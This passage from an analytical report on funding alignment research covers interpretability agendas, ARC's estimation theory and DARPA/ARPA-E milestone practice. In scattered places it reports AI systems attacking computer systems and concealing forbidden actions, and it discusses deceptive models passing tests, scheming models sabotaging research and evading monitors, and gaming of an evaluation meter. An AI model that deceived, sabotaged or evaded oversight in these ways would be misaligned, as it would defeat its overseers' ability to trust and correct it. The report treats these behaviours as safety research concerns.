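In December 2026 this has not happened. Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If "by 2027" meant before 2027 began, the goal will almost certainly be missed. If it meant by the end of 2027, Anthropic has about thirteen months left, and progress in 2026 makes that deadline look less hopeless than it would have after the SAE results of early 2025.

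The bigger difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a tool detects "most model problems", because nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. Amodei also didn't say how often a tool must succeed to do so "reliably". To make the goal testable, Anthropic could have outsiders plant a hundred problems of agreed kinds in new models, add some clean models, and require auditors to find at least 51 of the problems with few false alarms. Even this test would cover only the problems someone had thought to plant. Casper's forecasts were less ambitious, but anyone could start scoring them on the day the paper appeared.

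### The dispute over direction

Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully. In July 2025, he told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time might be enough when combined with other safety methods. His team's December essay set out a research strategy based on this change of mind.

The essay gives practical reasons for doubting that full reverse-engineering is close. SAEs still make substantial errors, which show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. And many behaviours that now matter for safety involve large models working through long tasks with tools, where most existing techniques struggle.

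Nanda's team also thinks it is too easy for researchers to fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and believes it would have progressed much faster if it had measured performance on tasks. It now wants researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task that gives feedback on it, and try the simplest methods first. Curiosity-driven projects get a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers have to test them on a task too. The team wants most work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that is useful in two to five. It thinks people should judge full reverse-engineering in the same way, but doesn't want it to stop.

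Gao made the opposite case the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can quickly show a programmer that several assumptions were wrong. He also thinks very advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

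Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation, or remove everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour, and see whether the model still works. As evidence of progress, he compares the sizes of circuits found in 2022 and now. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. His group now needs about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. But his group trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models have become 250 times easier to explain. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that his methods will extend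 to existing models.

He also admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress. A funder could reasonably find it less encouraging, since a test that everyone fails can't identify the better teams.

One commenter objected that no person could hold enough detail to understand a large model fully, and that settling for good partial answers would make Gao's programme much like Nanda's. Another defended Gao, arguing that if developers train a model whenever an interpretability tool flags misbehaviour, they also reward the model for thinking in ways the tool can't read. Someone who understood the cause could fix the problem without that side effect, so full understanding might remain useful for longer. On this view, how much to spend on full understanding depends partly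 on whether there are ten years left to achieve it.

Some critics reject Nanda's demand for a visible payoff. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to say in advance how their theories would change the world. The comparison is fair for individual discoveries, but funders would also need to know how many equally open-ended projects led nowhere. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers examples closer to AI, such as a 2013 method for explaining image models that its inventors used to build a better model. Most of these examples improved capabilities, though, so they give an alignment funder only indirect support.

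A year later, Anthropic's team moved closer to Nanda's position. Lindsey said it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but he also gave two others. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been thinking.

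The change is therefore weaker evidence against full understanding than it might seem. A team that still believed in the long-term goal might have made the same choice, because urgent problems had become more common and the tools for working on them had improved.

### Which early result would have helped

The most useful early evidence would have come from comparing SAEs with the simplest available method on a task where researchers already knew the right answer. Linear probes and labelled datasets existed well before 2023, so a team could have run this comparison for very little money. Google DeepMind says that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

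| Part of the agenda | Striking examples | Result against simpler methods | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes and simple steering | Few at first | They often were the simpler method, and often won | In practical use |
| SAEs for detecting known concepts | Many | Usually no better, often worse | Lower priority |
| SAEs for discovering the unexpected | Many | Rarely tested on their own | Still useful for exploration |
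| NLAs | Many | Better in an automated audit | Used in Anthropic's audits |

The comparisons would mostly have distinguished these rows from one another, which striking examples would not have done. They would have helped less with discovery, because a probe can only test for something a researcher has already named. A blind audit is a better test of discovery, but it would have been harder to run in 2023, when models showed fewer of the relevant behaviours and researchers had less practice at planting them.

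Hindsight makes it easy to be too confident about this. Losing an early comparison would have been ambiguous evidence, since new techniques often lose to well-tuned old ones before they improve. Suppose half of the techniques that eventually succeed lose their first comparison, against 90% of those that fail. A loss would then have reduced a 30% chance of success to 19%, which is a reason to delay scaling but not to stop. These numbers are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from a single agenda. Casper's forecasts also look especially good now because events matched them. A fair assessment of early critics would include those who dismissed techniques that later worked.

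In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition, the reason researchers built SAEs, had been a misreading. He says the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer looked mixed up because of fixable flaws in the model's design. When he trained a version with modern improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's strong positive and strong negative responses, counted separately) have one main job. In 2023, Anthropic's raters had given the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. If Cammarata is right, SAEs failed partly because most neurons were already fairly easy to interpret without them, and Gao's more ambitious goal could be closer than the SAE results suggest.

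Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

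These predictions are stronger evidence than SAEs had at a similar stage, but some caution from 2024 still applies. Bushnaq warned that a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training compute. The 95% comes from distinguishing a neuron's real triggers from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from near misses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results hold for jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

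Nobody yet knows how this work will turn out, so it is a better test of the lesson from SAEs than SAEs themselves. Before scaling it, a funder could plant hidden objectives in several models and give one group of auditors the neuron descriptions, another NLAs, and a third only the models' written answers. Each group would get the same amount of time, and someone would record beforehand how many objectives they expect each group to find.

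## Judging theoretical agendas that have no prototype

A blind audit needs a tool that auditors can use, but theorists often have only a conjecture and part of a proof. Their work can therefore stay at readiness levels 1 to 3 for years. The NASA data on delay start at level 4, so they don't cover this work.

Theorists can fairly object that levels and milestones are the wrong way to judge their work. Milestones favour agendas that already have something to count. A theorist who has to show a rising score can usually get one by switching to an easier problem, which may leave the harder one unsolved. Early progress in theory often means finding a better question, which nobody can schedule.

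A field without agreed methods may also be the one that most needs slow research. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and recently came back to run it, argues this in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects many of them to fail together, so funding more of the same would offer little protection. Developers who then managed to delay would probably gain months or years, not decades, and would spend much of that time on emergencies, so theory that takes years has to start before anyone can show that it is needed.

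This is a good reason to fund some theory, but it doesn't help a funder choose which theory to fund, because long periods without results are common in both successful and failed programmes.

### Estimating what a network does without running it

Arb Research lists the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme as heuristic explanations. Developers normally learn how a model behaves by running it on many inputs and averaging the results, which doesn't work for very rare events. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. Someone who understood the network well enough to know that the conditions were independent could multiply the three probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probabilities separately would take about three million samples, whereas finding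 the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from reasoning about the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because each test changes the estimate only for the input tested. It would rise to 1 only with an explanation of why the network always gives 1. ARC wants this much caution because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tries.

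ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large as the network. A program would use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that estimate.

In 2025 ARC organised its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator which, given a short enough explanation and the computing time of *N* runs, achieves

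mean squared error ≤ (variance of the output) / *N*

This is the accuracy of *N* random samples. ARC expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

### The ingredients so far

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the personal view of Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He lists five ingredients that the plan needs and acknowledges that ARC has few of them.

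| Ingredient | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | They work for wide networks with random weights |
| A way to find structure as training creates it, and to tell the estimator | ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | ARC has specific technical questions but has spent little time on them |
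| A mathematical definition of what to reward | Winer considers this the most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would notice good results that came about for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has stated a precise conjecture |

The estimators are the most advanced. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with inputs that follow a bell curve and calculate how each layer changes the distribution. They keep track of the means, the covariances and, for more accuracy, higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution has moved from a bell curve. For a network of width *n* and an acceptable error ε, the computing times grow as follows:

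sampling: *n*²/ε²

Wu and colleagues' method: *n*/ε²

They proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when the acceptable error is small enough. In experiments on more ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The method could sometimes estimate the probability of an event 100 times rarer than 1/*N* to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as *N* samples take, even though *N* samples would almost never contain such an event.

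But a network with random weights has learned nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects that step to be much harder.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to understand small trained networks, and its results show how much harder this gets as the networks grow. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully understands one with 10 parameters, and calculated from its weights that it errs about once in 13,000 tries. It more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but doesn't understand one with 432 despite a lot of work. Commercial models have billions of parameters or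 more.

### Four tests for a theory

A theory should pose a problem precise enough that an answer can be shown to be wrong. ARC had no benchmark for its estimates before 2025, but now anyone can compare an estimate with sampling. Mechanistic anomaly detection is still not precise enough, since Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work. Even the matching sampling principle isn't fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and so could reject an inconvenient counterexample as the wrong kind of estimator.

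*Counterexamples that the theory survives* are also evidence in its favour, if the repair does more than exclude the counterexample. ARC's first version of the principle failed because the "explanation" could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A more serious problem comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training, before anything is hidden, but it hasn't yet shown that this works.

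A *solved special case* is worth more if it contains the difficulty that makes the general problem hard. ARC's results on random networks don't contain it, because the difficulty lies in what networks learn. The 432-parameter model does contain some of it. To meet ARC's public standard for this model, a method must match sampling's accuracy for the same amount of computation, on average over slightly altered copies of the model. Averaging matters because an estimate for a single model could be right by luck. A commenter on Christiano's post reported calculating the original model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private, and matching one known figure would not meet ARC's standard.

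The last test is whether the agenda makes a prediction that experiments can check. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for the best estimates of random networks' average outputs, by any method. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but admitted that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper.

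The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and variations of sampling tended to do best. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that one entrant's sampling method scored 23 times better than their analytic one. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. This worked, and in *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth at the time, measured a roughly 200-fold advantage for analytic methods over sampling.

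The contest supports ARC's claim about wide networks and shows that depth is still a serious problem. It can't refute ARC's prediction, because the prediction was about the best possible algorithm and the contestants may not have found it. ARC could have made a riskier prediction by naming the depth at which its methods would start to lose.

### Results that should change a funder's mind

The entries below are based on these ingredients and list what to look for next. Christiano himself uses the comparison with the compute needed for training, but the other entries are proposals, not ARC's own milestones.

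| Ingredient | Evidence for the programme | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators | They beat sampling on deeper networks too | Sampling keeps winning as depth grows |
| Structure from training | One automatic method passes the 432-parameter test and then works on larger models | Every network needs its own hand-made analysis, or explaining networks gets expensive faster than training them |
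| Real-world inputs | Estimates beat running the network on the same examples | The advantage disappears when nobody knows the exact distribution of inputs |
| What to reward | A definition separates improving the world from persuading the user that it has improved | A model can lower its estimated risk by hiding the evidence |

The second row matters most. Winer says good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. He is confident that neural networks have good explanations, but thinks it more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within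 6 to 12 months.

Suppose a funder accepts the 10% chance of success and thinks ARC has a 60% chance of passing the 432-parameter test within a year if it will eventually succeed, and a 15% chance if it will fail. A pass would raise the probability of success to 31%, and a year without one would lower it to 5%. The 60% and 15% are invented, but with any plausible figures the test would be a more useful milestone than another theorem about random networks.

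Even complete success on the first three rows would leave the fourth unresolved. Another commenter argued that you can't tell from a network's weights whether it serves people well, because that depends on what people meant and what happens to them. In reply to a similar objection, Christiano said that ARC has some ideas but "far from a complete story".

### When theory is too slow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, studied highly capable agents mathematically. Its researchers wanted to know what it means for such an agent to reason well, and how to design one that keeps its intended goals and lets people correct it. Some of their work passes the tests above. In 2016 they published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They also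 looked for ways to make an agent accept being switched off, and found faults in their own proposals. But they derived few predictions that anyone could test on modern neural networks.

In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That December, MIRI (2024) added that it considered such a catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI now works mainly to inform policymakers and the public, though it still supports some technical research. It explained in a newsletter that it had also become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

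MIRI's verdict covered experimental work as well as theory, so it says little about whether theory is the worse bet. It does show why funders should ask separately whether a theory is likely to work and whether it is likely to work in time. A theory with a 30% chance of succeeding eventually, and a one-in-three chance of being ready in time if it does, has only a 10% chance of being useful. (Christiano's 10% already includes the deadline.)

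### Progress, excuses and time limits

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a theory that keeps changing. He described a scientific research programme as a "hard core" of ideas that researchers refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

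ARC's hard core, in Lakatos's sense, is the belief that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation. When an estimator fails, ARC's researchers conclude that they haven't found the right explanation yet, so no single failure can refute the belief. Lakatos would have allowed this as long as the adjustments produced something new. ARC's change of goal in 2025 met that condition, because it led to the proofs and experiments on random networks. Making the contest networks shallower looks more like an excuse, although ARC had already published its claim that the method improves with width.

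Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes works much better in hindsight than in advance. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5, and for decades his supporters had to blame impure samples. About a century later, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos used this case himself and accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the distinction can never justify abandoning a programme.

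Lakatos thought research foundations should refuse money to degenerating programmes, a rule that would have denied funding to Prout's supporters. Alignment funders can't wait a century, so they have to set a time limit themselves and accept that they will sometimes cut funding for a theory that was right. A small grant that keeps one or two people working on the theory would reduce the harm from that mistake.

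### What to try first

A time limit is more useful if researchers spend it on the hard parts. In his 2018 essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt advises starting with the steps that have the highest chance of failure per unit of time. If a project needs every step to succeed, an early failure saves the time the remaining steps would have taken.

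Suppose a project has two steps, A and B, which take times *a* and *b* and fail with probabilities *p* and *q*. Starting with A takes *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and starting with B takes *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. A should therefore come first if

*p*/*a* > *q*/*b*

Suppose extending ARC's estimators to deeper random networks would take 6 months, with a 20% chance of failing, and explaining a small trained network would take 12 months, with a 70% chance of failing. The chance of failing per month of work is 3.3% for the random networks and 5.8% for the trained network, so the trained network should come first even though it takes twice as long. Starting with the trained network takes 13.8 months on average, compared with 15.6 for the reverse order.

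ARC has partly done the opposite, taking an easier step first. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team moved from earlier work on rare outputs to simpler networks with random weights. This could still be right, because this simple form of Steinhardt's rule assumes that finishing one step doesn't make another easier, and ARC thinks it will learn from random networks how to handle trained ones. A funder could ask which lessons from random networks have already helped with trained ones. If few lessons have, the argument for doing the easier step first gets weaker each year.

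### Theory that AI systems can help with

AI could make some of this slow work much faster. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they can rely on experiments or, in mathematics, on proofs. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. He is most optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal methods can check, and wants to use the results to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

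ARC's programme contains all these kinds of work. Estimators can be scored on their error, and other people, or increasingly computers, can check the proofs of theorems. But only argument can settle whether "mechanistic" is the right requirement, or what a model should be aligned to.

The contest shows how quickly the measurable part can progress. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, but Claude wrote every line of the estimator's code. Together they published a working method and 25 ideas that had failed. In the second phase, the organisers had to ban computation that their meter didn't count, and ARC had warned that someone could hack the meter itself.

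As AI makes such gains easier to produce, they will become weaker evidence for the agenda that produced them. Human theorists' time will be better spent on the conceptual questions, where Christiano fears that AI systems may go on producing "slop". Carlsmith adds that a scheming model might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. A proof checker can catch false proofs whether a human or an AI wrote them, but it can't catch a true theorem that addresses the wrong question. Funders could therefore ask theorists to label each milestone as checkable by experiment, by proof or only by argument, and pay outside critics to look for flaws in the milestones that rest on argument alone.

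## Setting milestones and stopping rules: DARPA and ARPA-E

A time limit is only useful if somebody enforces it, and two American research agencies have long tried to do so. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, was founded in 1958, and ARPA-E has applied DARPA's methods to energy technology since 2009. Both give research teams technical targets with deadlines and can stop funding teams that miss them.

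### How a DARPA programme runs

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) attributes much of DARPA's character to its roughly 100 programme managers. They come from universities, companies or other parts of government, and leave after three to five years. A manager looks for a military need that new research might meet, talks to scientists and military users, and then must persuade the agency's leaders to pay for a programme. The manager also chooses the teams, without outside peer review.

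Managers usually divide a programme into phases and set numerical targets for each. DARPA often pays a separate group to run the tests, so that teams don't evaluate their own work. In its programme on verified software, for example, professional hackers attacked the drones that the researchers had tried to secure. There may be a go/no-go review between phases, which is a scheduled decision to continue, change or stop a project according to its milestones.

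A good target comes from what users need. In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on electricity storage and funded only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Storage that cheap would have transformed the electricity industry, so any team that hit the target would have had a product worth buying.

Go/no-go reviews were prominent at DARPA under directors George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008). In the 1960s and 1990s, the agency relied more on broad calls for ideas and on backing the right people. DARPA's most famous success, the internet's forerunner ARPANET, dates from the 1960s, so it is not evidence for strict milestones.

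When managers serve short terms, a project can lose the person who believed in it. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the US National Academies, found no sign that this did harm. About 70% of the projects it examined had changed programme director at least once, and these were no more likely than the others to end early or finish with a bad rating. But Azoulay and colleagues point out that managers who leave so soon are less accountable for how their programmes turn out.

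They also think the model suits only research with measurable goals and smaller goals along the way. Their example of a poor fit is the BRAIN Initiative's aim of revolutionising our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure progress towards it. By this standard, a deception monitor fits the model well and agent foundations fits it badly. There is also evidence for a looser approach, since biologists whose funder let them freely change direction published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose grants had predefined aims.

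### Heilmeier's questions, applied to debate

Heilmeier gave DARPA a set of questions for anyone proposing research, and both agencies still, in effect, ask applicants to answer them. The table paraphrases the questions and gives sample answers for an imaginary team seeking three years of funding to develop debate between AI models.

| Question | The debate team's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Help a person choose the right answer to a question they couldn't settle alone, by having two AI systems argue about it |
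| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | They rate answers directly, which fails when they can't tell a good answer from a bad one |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and a mistake may be easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out |
| Who cares? | Developers who will have to supervise work that people can't check |
| What are the risks? | The better debater may win with a false answer, or both may gain from hiding the same thing |
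| How much will it cost? | Salaries, computing power and paid judges, all of which the team can estimate |
| How long will it take? | Three years for the experiments, and an unknown time before anyone can rely on the method |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Mid-term: judges who watch a debate do better than judges with a single AI adviser. Final: unclear |

The final exam is the hardest to specify, because an examiner can't mark the judges' choices without knowing the answers. The mid-term exam avoids this by using questions whose answers the examiner knows but the judges don't. However, a team could pass it and still fail with much more capable debaters.

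A partial solution is to test judges on open questions that someone will settle later. Judges could watch debates about whether unproved mathematical statements are true, record their verdicts, and wait for computer-checked proofs, which AI systems now produce often enough to make this practical. However, mathematics may be unusually easy to debate because each step is either valid or not. A funder who accepts a substitute test like this should write down what it leaves out before the results arrive, because afterwards people will be tempted to treat a pass as meeting the original milestone.

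"Who cares?" seems easier, but a vague answer can hide the fact that nobody has agreed to use the result.

### What became of DARPA's finished programmes

DARPA successfully completed 150 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) tried to find out how many had transitioned, meaning that their technology had moved to the people who would use it. The auditors could not produce a reliable figure because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. They instead examined a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors that had helped programmes transition.

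The two most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) lists the other two, which appeared later, as working with transition partners, such as the agencies that might buy the technology, and achieving clearly defined technical goals.

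Ten programmes are too few to show how much each factor matters, and early demand for a technology is easier to spot once you know it was adopted. But if GAO is right, technical milestones cover only one of the four factors, and a team could meet every milestone and still produce something nobody uses. DARPA's regular programme reviews did not consistently assess plans for transition. GAO recommended that they do so, but the Defense Department thought its existing arrangements were enough, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

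A funder of alignment research can ask about demand before awarding a grant. If the project is a monitor for today's models, the team should be able to name a developer who would run it and say what result would persuade that developer to do so. A technique for future models has no customer yet, so it matters more who will continue the work after the grant ends.

It would be a mistake to make attracting investors an early milestone for every team. ARPA-E advises its teams on commercialisation and in 2015 began rating their progress towards the market. The National Academies warned that having to attract investors before anyone knew whether the technology worked could burden early-stage projects.

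### How often ARPA-E changed or ended projects

ARPA-E is the best source of numbers on active management, because it opened its internal records to two researchers, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analysed them for the 2017 assessment. The average award was $2.3 million. Most projects for which ARPA-E recorded a readiness level were at levels 2 to 4 by the teams' own account, a range that also covers much of alignment research. (The agency has since stopped collecting readiness levels.)

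Every quarter, programme directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed important go/no-go milestones and might not recover. They gave green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The table shows what happened next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
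|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If each rating depended only on the one before, a project rated red would have about a 74% chance of a better rating a year later. That figure overstates the case for patience because projects that ARPA-E ended have no later ratings, so the table shows recovery only among projects the agency kept. A rating could also improve because the director had made the milestone easier.

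Directors changed milestones often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher because the database did not record changes to targets or dates. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might lower the target, move the deadline or drop the milestone. When a team succeeded easily, the director might make later milestones harder. This is sensible management, but it makes the share of milestones met hard to interpret.

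ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. Elsewhere the assessment counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%. On average, budgets grew by $0.2 million and projects ran half a year longer than planned. All but three of the projects that ended early had a red rating in their last quarter. But ARPA-E had no automatic rule for stopping projects, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end. The National Academies defend this discretion, arguing that a strict rule might end a project because its lead scientist had been ill for a few months.

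In a later paper, *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) report that staff changed timelines especially often and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. They conclude that active management reduces the risk of a portfolio, so an agency can start riskier projects. This is plausible because an agency that can stop a failing project has less to lose by trying it.

### What the cut projects might have achieved

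Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects of a similar final size that had not been cut. Perhaps the agency had correctly identified the weak projects, but cuts can also do damage, for instance when a team can no longer afford to run an experiment it spent a year preparing. The records can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how the same projects would have done without the cuts.

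Suppose a hypothetical project costs £10 million and has a 10% chance of success. A funder could spend £2 million on the first year and continue only if the team passes a test. Projects that would eventually succeed have an 80% chance of passing, and those that would fail have a 20% chance.

| | Pay for everything | Stop after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending per project | £10 million | £4.08 million |
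| Chance of success | 10% | 8% |
| Expected spending per success | £100 million | £51 million |

The stopping rule nearly halves the cost per success but loses one success in five. If only 40% of the eventual successes passed the test, the cost per success would be about £94 million, so the rule would save almost nothing per success and lose most of the successes. We can't tell from ARPA-E's data which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on the share of good projects that fail the test, and a funder stops tracking projects once they fail.

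Funders could estimate that figure by continuing a few projects they would otherwise stop. If ten projects narrowly fail a review, the funder could choose two at random, pay for another year and compare their results with the review panel's predictions. The sample would start tiny and grow with each round, but even a few recoveries would be a reason to make the rule less strict.

A second National Academies evaluation, published in August 2026, compared companies that received ARPA-E awards with those the agency had turned down. According to Lowry, in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, the funded companies went on to obtain more patents and follow-on funding. Grist gives the totals as more than 1,400 patents and over $20 billion in further funding, from about $4 billion of grants. The agency presumably tried to pick the better applicants, so some of the difference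 would have existed without the awards. The comparison also measures the combined effect of money, advice and reputation, so it can't show whether the milestones helped.

An earlier, less favorable study, reported in Physics Today, found that ARPA-E's start-ups patented at twice the rate after their awards but succeeded no more often than start-ups in the comparison groups. Patents are an early output that people can count, much like papers in alignment research.

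The 2026 evaluation recommended that ARPA-E do more to share the lessons of projects that missed their milestones. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), the temporary first head of ARPA-H, a newer agency for health research, makes a similar demand of all agencies that follow the DARPA model. More and more governments are copying DARPA, as Britain has with ARIA, and they need to know when and why the model fails.

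### Strategic Computing: milestones that depended on each other

Milestones contributed to the problems of Strategic Computing, a DARPA program that aimed at machine intelligence. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who had rare access to the agency's archives, recount its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

The plan resembled a pyramid, with each layer supporting the next. New chips would make faster computers possible, the computers would run better programs for vision, speech and reasoning, and those programs would go into three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. DARPA scheduled the layers together, so the vehicle's later demonstrations depended on other teams delivering, in time, vision software and computers far better than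 those of 1983.

If a demonstration needs three new technologies and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be is only 34%. Funding two independent teams for each technology raises this to 75%, because each technology then has a 91% chance. This is one reason DARPA and ARPA-E often pay competing teams to work on the same problem. A second team helps much less if both teams share an assumption that turns out to be false.

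Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle, met its early deadlines. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road at about walking pace, and later it went faster. But its vision system was so sensitive to shadows and the angle of the sun that it could work one day and fail the next. The need to demonstrate the vehicle also favoured whatever would work on the test track by the deadline over the more general vision research that the programme was supposed to draw on. DARPA gave up on the vehicle in the late 1980s. Roland and Shiman judge that the programme produced useful technology, especially in parallel computing, but did not connect the parts into intelligent machines.

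Alignment plans can have the same structure. For example, a developer might plan to supervise a powerful model with AI assistants, check the assistants with interpretability tools, and build those tools with the help of other AI systems. Each team could report good progress while assuming that the others will finish on time. A funder should ask what each milestone depends on, and whether the work would still be useful if the other parts were never finished.

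### Explainable AI: what the user tests established

In DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions. Each team took its own approach, so one team's failure did not stop the rest. The programme also tested the explanations on people. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 12,700 participants in its user studies, most of whom took part online without supervision.

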